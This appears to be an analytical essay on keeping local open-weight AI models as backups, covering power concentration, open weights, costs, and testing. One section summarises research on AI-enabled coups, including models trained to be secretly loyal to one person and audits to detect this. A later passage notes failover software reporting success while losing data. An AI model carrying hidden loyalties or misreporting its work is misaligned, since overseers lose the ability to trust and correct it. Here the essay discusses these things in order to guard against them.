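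Households compare better with AI companies when counted together. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, 40 million desktops like the lawyer's could match their output. But the owners would have to keep the machines running day and night and agree on how to use them, while a company's management can assign all its processors to one task. The households would also have a weaker model, and the companies have added more processors since then.

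How much a gap in computing power matters depends on the task. The reporter can read her leaked pages in a week no matter how many processors the government has. But when two sides are searching for flaws in computer systems, the side that can make a million attempts will probably find more of them first.

A state could also monitor its population with only a small part of a data centre. Suppose 50 million people each write 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens. The total is 50 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the data centre's daily output, and reading them would take an even smaller share of its capacity because models process text faster than they generate it. A dissident's local model keeps her questions secret, but she needs encryption to stop the state from reading what she sends her friends.

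### What remains in a few hands

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give others the means to make the next one. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that supposedly open AI is often closed in practice, and that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates their point, arguing that if a company trains a model on secret data, using computers only it can afford, publishing the weights spreads the product but not "the capacity to produce or contest it".

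This is right about producing models but seems too strong about contesting them, since outsiders can test a published model in ways that a host could forbid or prevent. They can also retrain it to remove a political slant they dislike, although they still depend on somebody else to train its successor.

Konwinski answers with the history of the internet. It began as a research network on open protocols, although the telecom and computing companies of the time might have built something closed. But even though the protocols stayed open, Amazon, Google and Meta grew enormous on top of them. All three are among the five companies that now own most AI computing power.

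Use of open-weight models can also become concentrated among a few developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face as a rough measure of which developers people rely on. It found that the share held by Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply, while independent developers and Chinese companies had gained. It also reported signs that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen might become dominant next. A user who replaces Claude with a local copy of Qwen is no longer subject to Anthropic's control over access, but depends on Alibaba for new models.

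Much of the open-weight movement depends on one chipmaker too. Nvidia sells many of the processors, publishes its own models and is buying Hugging Face. Gladstein writes that when Jensen Huang appeared to have resigned as Nvidia's head, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights might dwindle, and that his return revived it. A movement meant to prevent dependence on a few powerful people shouldn't be so sensitive to one man's career.

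### The models that companies keep to themselves

Benchmarks compare open-weight models only with models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe their companies can release them safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, though worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had no plan to release "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than Mythos. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

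Nobody outside the AI labs knows how many months their unreleased models are ahead of the best public ones. If the lead were six months, and the frontier kept improving at its recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the unreleased models would be 7 points ahead. A good local model, which is 12 points behind the best public models, would then be 19 points behind the unreleased ones.

Mills describes a debate about whether companies should permanently keep their future frontier models internal. Outsiders might then get only products for particular fields, such as science or business. That could also slow the development of open-weight models, because some developers seem to train theirs partly on closed models' answers, which they couldn't collect without access.

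Private copies don't limit the power a company gains from models it keeps internal, since nobody can download a model that hasn't been published. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which applies to power as much as to accidents. Employees could use such a model to influence an election or a market, and outsiders might not know it existed. Rules that require companies to disclose their strongest internal models and let outside inspectors examine them would do more to limit this power than any number of private copies.

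### What would stop a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which a few people use AI to seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI systems could take over their work and obey whoever controls them. A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and other companies and agencies might then adopt it without knowing. Or a small group might have far stronger AI for strategy, weapons or hacking than everyone else.

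Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and shared access to strong systems among institutions that can check each other. Private copies help with only some of this. A citizen with a model on a laptop can't provide the check that an officer provides by refusing to fire on a crowd. Researchers can examine published weights for hidden loyalties more thoroughly than they can examine a hosted model, but they may still miss them. The model a plotter uses may also never be public.

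Local control does help with the everyday problem of whom a machine obeys. In *Open Weight Durability*, James Betker says he wouldn't want a household robot that answered to anyone outside his family or had internet access. He suggests that robot makers publish their models, since they make their money selling hardware.

Hadshar has also warned about slower routes to the same result, such as rising inequality or AI that leaves people unable to tell what is true. Local models may be more useful here. For example, a newspaper is harder to mislead if it can check a government's figures with a model the government doesn't control.

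In both cases, the copies that matter most belong to institutions. A parliamentary committee with GLM-5.3 on its own server could analyse a ministry's contracts without telling any supplier which ones it suspected. It has researchers, legal powers and an audience, so a strong model would add to power it already has. Ten thousand households with laptop models would probably do less to restrain the ministry. The political argument is therefore stronger for open-weight releases, and for servers for courts, newspapers and universities, than for a purchase by the lawyer.

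### People who benefit without downloading anything

When an open-weight model keeps the price of hosted AI down, every customer pays less, including those who never use open-weight models. Economists call something like this a public good, because it is hard to exclude anyone from the benefit and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. People tend to spend too little on public goods because each person can leave the cost to others.

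If the lawyer wants to contribute anyway, buying a computer is an inefficient way to do it. Her $2,800 goes to Apple, and Alibaba gets nothing when she downloads Qwen. Training a small model like hers takes about $1.2 million of rented computing, the price of some 430 of these desktops. Even with all the other costs, a few thousand buyers could pool their money and pay for a new model that everyone could use. Raffel's proposal for public funding would spread the cost even more widely. She could also ask her bar association to defend open releases when legislators consult it.

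The strongest argument that private copies limit concentrated power is that open-weight models need users as well as money. Volunteers write much of the software that runs these models, make compressed copies and report faults. If everyone left this work to others, few people would know how to use the models. Open-weight models then couldn't restrain the prices of companies that sell hosted AI, because customers would have no realistic way to leave. People who rely on open-weight models for their work are also more likely to object if a government tries to ban them.

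This is a good reason for some people to use local models, but a weaker one for buying new hardware. Someone who runs a small model on an old laptop, reports a fault and shows two colleagues how it works contributes more than someone who leaves a $10,000 machine unused. Each additional user also adds less as the number grows, because the first thousand testers will find most of a model's obvious faults and the millionth user will probably find none.

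### Whether spreading AI would lead to tighter control

Drago and Laine want to spread AI, but they think this could backfire. If a terrorist used a widely available model to kill many people, frightened voters might accept much stricter control over AI, and governments seldom give up emergency powers quickly. They expect small incidents to change little, and the strongest reaction to follow either a mass-casualty attack that clearly involved AI or a catastrophe that an AI system caused by itself.

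In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world where technology lets almost anyone destroy a city, and everybody has to wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can intervene in time. He was exploring what safety might require, and he also discussed the danger of tyranny. Drago and Laine cite this kind of surveillance as a warning of what people may accept if nobody makes the world safer in other ways.

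The events of 2026 give mixed evidence. The harshest American order of the year targeted Fable 5, a closed model, so a government doesn't need open weights as a reason to intervene. But the government could carry out that order by sending a letter to one company. If an open-weight model caused the same alarm, officials might try blunter measures, such as monitoring downloads or restricting powerful home computers. Open models could therefore make broad restrictions more likely after a disaster.

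One compromise is to publish the weights of most models but withhold those of the most dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes several tiers, with open weights in all but the top one. This would preserve private copies and some competition. It would also formally give a few companies control of the strongest systems, so it makes sense only with independent checks on those companies.

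Some models may belong in such a tier even though the companies have a commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to let someone else decide which ones.

Drago and Laine would rather reduce what an attacker could achieve with any model, open or closed. They want laboratories that make DNA to order to screen their customers, cities to test wastewater for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite old, vulnerable software. People who want capable AI to stay in private hands have a particular reason to support these measures, because a pandemic that someone started with an open-weight model would be the strongest argument yet for taking such models away.

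## When a local model is worth its cost compared with other backups

For someone thinking of keeping a local model, the five premises come down to one comparison. As a backup, the model is worth its cost when

*p × L × c × (1 − q) > C*

Here *p* is the chance of a covered loss in a given year, and *L* is the harm that loss would do to someone with no backup. *c* is the share of that harm the local model would avert. *q* is the chance that the same event disables the local model, so 1 − *q* is the chance that it works when needed. *C* is the yearly cost of keeping it, including the owner's time. The left side is the harm the local model averts in an average year.

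Suppose the lawyer's provider closes her account and she goes three months without hosted AI. She has to make 16 chronologies by hand, and the hosted model would have saved her $750 of time on each. She also loses $8,000 worth of help with legal research, so L is $20,000. Her local model would save her $600 on each chronology and nothing on the research, a total of $9,600, so c is about 0.5. She sets q at 0.1 to allow for a broken computer or a new rule against using AI on client papers. A $2,800 Mac Studio that lasts five years costs her $560 a year, and her time costs another $750. With electricity, a spare disk and repairs, C is about $1,500.

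The local model then prevents an average of $20,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = $9,000 of harm per covered loss. Dividing $1,500 by $9,000 gives a break-even p of about 17% a year, or one such loss every six years. There are no good figures on how often companies close honest customers' accounts, but a three-month exclusion is probably much rarer than that for most lawyers.

The table changes one input at a time.

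| Change | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| L is $5,000 | 67% |
| L is $100,000 | 3% |
| c is 0.2 | 42% |
| c is 0.8 | 10% |
| q is 0 | 15% |
| q is 0.5 | 30% |
| C is $300, because she already owns a suitable computer | 3% |
| C is $5,000 | 56% |

C is the term a lawyer can change most. If her present laptop can run the model and she spends two hours a year on it, the model is worth keeping even if she expects a serious loss only once in 30 years. A small error in q makes little difference to this result.

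Someone who faces several kinds of loss can work out the left side for each kind and add the results. Two-hour outages may happen many times a year, but each does little harm.

### How much harm a loss of access does

L is easy to overestimate, because people work around an outage or catch up afterwards. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with French and Portuguese users. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' output by 6.4%. A freelance programmer who bills $10,000 a month would have lost about $640.

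Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked only at the first days of the ban. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones produced slightly more. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that software releases fell for two business days and then quickly recovered. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days are too short to show the effect on work that takes weeks. Both results probably understate the harm that losing access would do today, since the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker and few people had built their work around it.

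More recent evidence concerns people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records every new program. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched these records with a list of outages at AI companies. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer people than usual released a new trading program. Over four days the shortfall was about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 31%. Programs that were already running kept trading as usual.

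These traders are an unusual group, but other people's work may follow the same pattern. An outage delays new work and affects what people have already built with AI much less. Wu also cites a study in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The lawyer's L is therefore large only if a delay causes her a loss she can't recover, such as by making her miss a court deadline.

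### Risk aversion and everyday use

People often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because one large loss hurts them more than many small premiums. The same reasoning can justify a local model even when p is below the break-even point. Suppose the lawyer has $40,000 in savings and losing half her money would hurt her equally however much she had, a common assumption in economics. Her break-even p then falls from 17% to about 11%.

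More caution doesn't always strengthen the case, though. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) studies weather insurance that pays a farmer nothing if only his own fields dry out. He then loses the premium as well as the crop, so the policy makes his worst outcome worse. Clarke shows that a farmer who cared only about the worst outcome would buy none of this insurance, and that demand for overpriced cover typically rises with risk aversion at first and then falls.

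The lawyer faces the same problem. Her worst possible loss in a year is $20,000 without a backup and $21,500 with a local model that fails when she needs it. If she is very cautious, she should care more about whether the backup will work than about how capable it is.

Using the local model for everyday work lowers her net cost, C. If it replaces $100 a month of hosted services, C falls from $1,500 to $300 a year and the break-even p falls to about 3%.

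### What the other backups survive

So far the rule has compared a local model with having no backup, but the lawyer could open an account with a second AI company for perhaps $240 a year. Suppose the second account would prevent 90% of her harm but would fail along with the first 20% of the time, and that the local model would also fail in half of those cases. The local model would then help her in only 10% of losses of access, saving her $10,000 each time, or $1,000 per loss on average. To justify spending $1,500 a year on it in addition to the second account, she would have to lose access for three months about three times every two years, which is impossible in practice.

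A local model is worth buying only for what it adds to the cheapest backup that meets most of the user's needs. How much it adds depends on which backups would still work after each kind of loss of access.

| Backup | One company cuts the user off | A government bars the user from its country's AI companies | The internet connection fails | Cost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider, same country | Works | Fails | Fails | Up to about $240 a year |
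| Provider in another country | Works | Works, unless the user's own government blocks it | Fails | Up to about $240 a year |
| Open-weight model on rented hosting | Works | Works if the cloud company is elsewhere | Fails | About $31,000 a year for one H100 left running |
| Server shared by several organizations | Works | Works | Works only on the premises | A share of the machine and its upkeep |
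| Publicly funded model, hosted | Works | Depends on who hosts it and where | Fails | Often nothing |
| Downloaded file and a plan to rent | Works after some hours | Works if the cloud company is elsewhere | Fails | A disk and a few hours a year |
| Local model | Works | Works | Works while there is power | About $1,500 a year for the lawyer |

*A second provider* is the best first backup for most people, but two AI companies can still fail together if they depend on the same cloud company. Wu found that 27% of the causes AI companies gave for outages were faults at a cloud company they relied on. The companies gave no cause in 95% of their reports, so the true share could be quite different.

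*A provider in another country* protects against an order like the one that removed Fable 5. If the lawyer keeps a foreign account alongside her American one, two governments would have to act at about the same time to cut off both. The research firm Forrester suggests foreign providers as backups. Replacing the American provider with a foreign one is a mistake, because the new provider has its own government and its own export rules. Forrester's *Total Recall* calls the urge to do so "understandable and wrong" for this reason, and Provos objects that moving to Z.ai's hosted service would only replace one foreign supplier with another. The lawyer would still have to check whether she may send client papers abroad.

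*Downloading a model now and renting a processor to run it later* suits people who would need a large model only in an emergency. In mid-October 2026, cloud companies advertised Nvidia's H100 processor at a median of $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026), and an index of actual transactions was $2.74. One H100 can hold the lawyer's model. If each of her 16 chronologies took two hours, she would pay about $113 at the median advertised price.

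Running GLM-5.3 would take about eight H100s, which together rent for about $28 an hour. Eighty hours would cost about $2,260, a tenth of the price of the Mac Studio that barely holds the model. Rental prices change quickly. Ewan Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* that the cloud company Nebius raised some of its rates by 17% to 21% on 1 October. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But even if rental prices doubled in an emergency, renting would be far cheaper than buying a machine that sits idle for years.

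*A shared server* lets several organizations split the price of a large machine. If six small law firms bought a $22,299 Mac Studio together, each would pay about $3,700, or $743 a year over five years. They would also need an administrator whom they all trusted with client files, which would be hard to find because the firms sometimes oppose each other in court. Sharing works better among organizations with few secrets from one another, such as public libraries.

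### Publicly funded models

A government can pay for a model and publish it for everyone. The best-known example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre train on a public supercomputer. They release the model under the Apache 2.0 licence and also publish the training data and code. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026 and plans version 2.0 for 2027.

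People can use Apertus without downloading it. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers it on computers supplied by partners including Amazon and Intel. In September the Swiss company Proton added it to Lumo, its AI assistant (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). A lawyer who uses either service depends on a host again, though not on one of the leading AI companies. If she loses that host, she or another company can still run the same model.

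EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Ticino, an Italian-speaking Swiss canton, translates sensitive government documents with Apertus on its own systems. Bajour, a small news outlet in Basel, runs the model locally to prepare its newsletter and search years of parliamentary transcripts. Bajour shares its tools with other news organizations, so they don't each have to build their own.

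Apertus is much weaker than the best alternatives. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The Swiss agency Liip compared version 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in a service that answers questions about the city of Zurich. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that Liip rated 59% of Apertus's answers to the public as good, against 87% of Luna's. On the same 20 questions, Apertus gave 15 good answers and Luna gave 19.

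Part of that difference came from how Liip set up the test. Apertus tokens cost Liip about four times as much, so it gave Apertus only half as much source text per question. It also used a weaker search program with Apertus. But an organization choosing a backup would face the same prices and might use the same free search programs, so the result is still a fair guide to what that organization would get.

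Apertus would therefore give the lawyer a smaller c than Qwen or Muse Glimmer at a similar cost. Its advantage is in the long run, because its makers' reason for publishing doesn't depend on sales, though it does depend on a public budget. Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Swissinfo reports that people disagree about whether it should.

### Insurance that pays money

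A business can also buy an insurance policy against cloud outages. The insurer AIG sells one that it developed with Parametrix, according to Artemis' *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*. A parametric policy pays when a measurable event happens, without a long investigation of the loss. *Critical Systems Outage Insurance*, a Parametrix page, lists cover of up to $150 million, with waiting periods that start at two hours. The 78-minute Claude outage in April would have been too short to trigger a policy with a two-hour waiting period.

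Such a policy could compensate a company for lost sales, but it wouldn't help the lawyer finish her chronology before a hearing. Because it covers outages, it presumably also wouldn't pay her if a provider closed her account. She would do better with a second account, which would at least let her do the work.

### Four users

The inputs in this table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible. Readers should replace them with their own.

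| User | p | L | c | q | C | Harm averted per year | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programmer | 10% | $4,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $800 | $144 | 56% |
| Small clinic | 15% | $12,000 | 0.7 | 0.15 | $2,560 | $1,071 | 36% |
| Newsroom under a hostile government | 40% | $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $3,000 | $7,200 | 17% |
| Casual user | 20% | $50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $20 | $4.50 | 89% |

*The freelance programmer* could lose access to her coding agents for two weeks, a loss of $4,000. A model on one machine can do some of the routine coding but little of the long autonomous work. She pays extra for a computer with more memory and spends about five hours a year on upkeep. If she also has eight outages a year that cost her $100 each, the local model prevents another $288 in losses. The total, $432, is still about half of what the local model costs her.

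A second hosted account would avert about $860 of the same harm for $240, under the earlier assumptions about how often two providers fail together. Once she has that account, the local model would avert only about $50 more a year. She should get the second account, and keep a local model only if she likes using it or has clients who forbid her to send their code to anyone.

*The clinic* uses a hosted model to summarize referral letters, under a contract that protects its patients' records. The covered loss is a change in the provider's terms, such as a new rule on keeping data, that forces the clinic to stop using the model. Its staff then spend 20 extra hours a week on the letters for 12 weeks, at $50 an hour. Summaries suit small models, so c is high. C includes the computer, $1,500 a year for a technician, and $500 for a 1% chance of a $50,000 data breach.

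As a spare, the local model would cost the clinic more than it could expect to save. If the clinic used the model every day and cancelled $2,400 of hosted subscriptions, the model's net cost would fall to $160 and the break-even p to about 2%. But the clinic's technician would then have to handle access controls, monitoring and breach notification. Cooley notes that a company that hosts open-weight models for others may offer contractual protections and established security. A clinic without a good technician should probably choose a second host with a suitable contract.

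*The newsroom* is the only one of the four for which the rule clearly favours a local model on continuity alone. The government may block foreign AI services or pressure them to close the newsroom's accounts, and the assumed cost of the delayed investigations is $50,000. That figure leaves out the danger to sources, which can't be measured in money and is a better reason to keep leaked papers on the newsroom's own computer.

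The backup's weak point is that the police may seize the organization's computers on the same day they block its accounts, so the table gives the backup only a 60% chance of surviving. A second computer at another address might cut the chance of losing the backup (q) from 40% to 20%. That would avert another $2,400 of harm a year, far more than the yearly cost of a $2,800 computer.

The newsroom also needs a backup that police can't seize in a raid. Almost Timely News' *4 Angles on Local AI* (2026) recommends a backup on a company's own hardware or with a host outside its jurisdiction. The newsroom should have both, and use the foreign host only for material that wouldn't endanger anyone if the government saw it.

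*The casual user* asks a chatbot for recipes and help with birthday speeches. Losing it for a month would be a nuisance, equivalent to losing perhaps $50. An hour spent installing a local model is worth more than the model would save, so a free account with another company is enough backup. Someone curious about local models can still try one on an old laptop as a hobby.

### A backup that works on the day

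If the lawyer never tested her model and it had only a 50% chance of working, in addition to the other risks, her break-even p would double to 33%. Testing the model can therefore help her as much as getting a much better one.

After Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday in June, Mykola Kondratiuk, who writes about AI on the programming site DEV Community, tried his most important workflow on another company's model. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, he describes two failures. His instructions relied on how Fable 5 behaved, and the new model gave vague answers until he spent twenty minutes rewriting the instructions. Then a step that should have fetched current data failed without an error message, and the model wrote a plausible answer from old data. He noticed only because he was looking for problems.

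Programs that switch automatically between providers can have similar faults. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) documents cases in which such a program lost parts of a conversation or garbled a model's instructions to other software while reporting that everything had worked. An owner therefore has to check a backup's output, not just whether the program reports that it is running.

Preparation starts with a list of tasks. Kondratiuk keeps one page that names each workflow, the model it uses, and whether it must keep running during an interruption or can wait. The lawyer, for example, would still need chronologies during an interruption, but marketing emails could wait. Forrester advises companies to include the AI models hidden inside products they buy. The clinic's dictation software might depend on the same hosted model as its letters, so both would fail at once.

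The owner should then test the backup on the tasks that must continue if access is lost. *Plan for the model going away* suggests running twenty real cases through the backup with the same tools and scoring as the original. This would take the lawyer perhaps a day and let her measure c instead of guessing it. Twenty cases are enough to show that a model is useless for a job, but too few to tell which of two similar models is better. If 15 of 20 chronologies are good, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

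She should keep the same cases and repeat them after every upgrade, because a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular job. When Liip moved from Apertus 1.0 to 1.5, the average score on its 20 questions rose from 4.40 to 4.70 out of 6. But the score on a question about Zurich's waste dump fell from 6 to 3, because the new version responded with a question about the kind of waste instead of an answer. solomonneas.dev's *Local LLM Fallback* also recommends a short technical check after upgrades to confirm that the program responds, that the expected models are there, and that the computer hasn't started accepting connections from outside.

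The lawyer also needs copies of her instructions and data outside her hosted AI account, since she would lose anything stored only there if she lost the account. In *A laptop, a folder, and a 5:21 PM email*, Baroi recommends keeping background information for AI models in plain text files that any model can read. The lawyer could keep a folder with her prompts, a sample chronology and her list of preferred date formats. She also needs her software's manual on the same disk as the weights and the installer, since she would normally look up problems online.

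Finally, she should rehearse with the network cable unplugged by restarting the computer, opening a real client file and making a complete chronology. She may find that the model works but the client file is in cloud storage, or that her word processor needs to check its licence online. The $1,500 already includes an hour of this every three months.

Someone who plans to rent a computer needs a different rehearsal. They should open the cloud account in advance, confirm that the cloud company will rent them the processors, and time how long it takes to get the model running. If the download site has removed the model, they will have to upload their own copy. At 50 megabits per second, uploading a 28-gigabyte file takes about an hour and a quarter, and uploading Kimi K3 takes almost three days.
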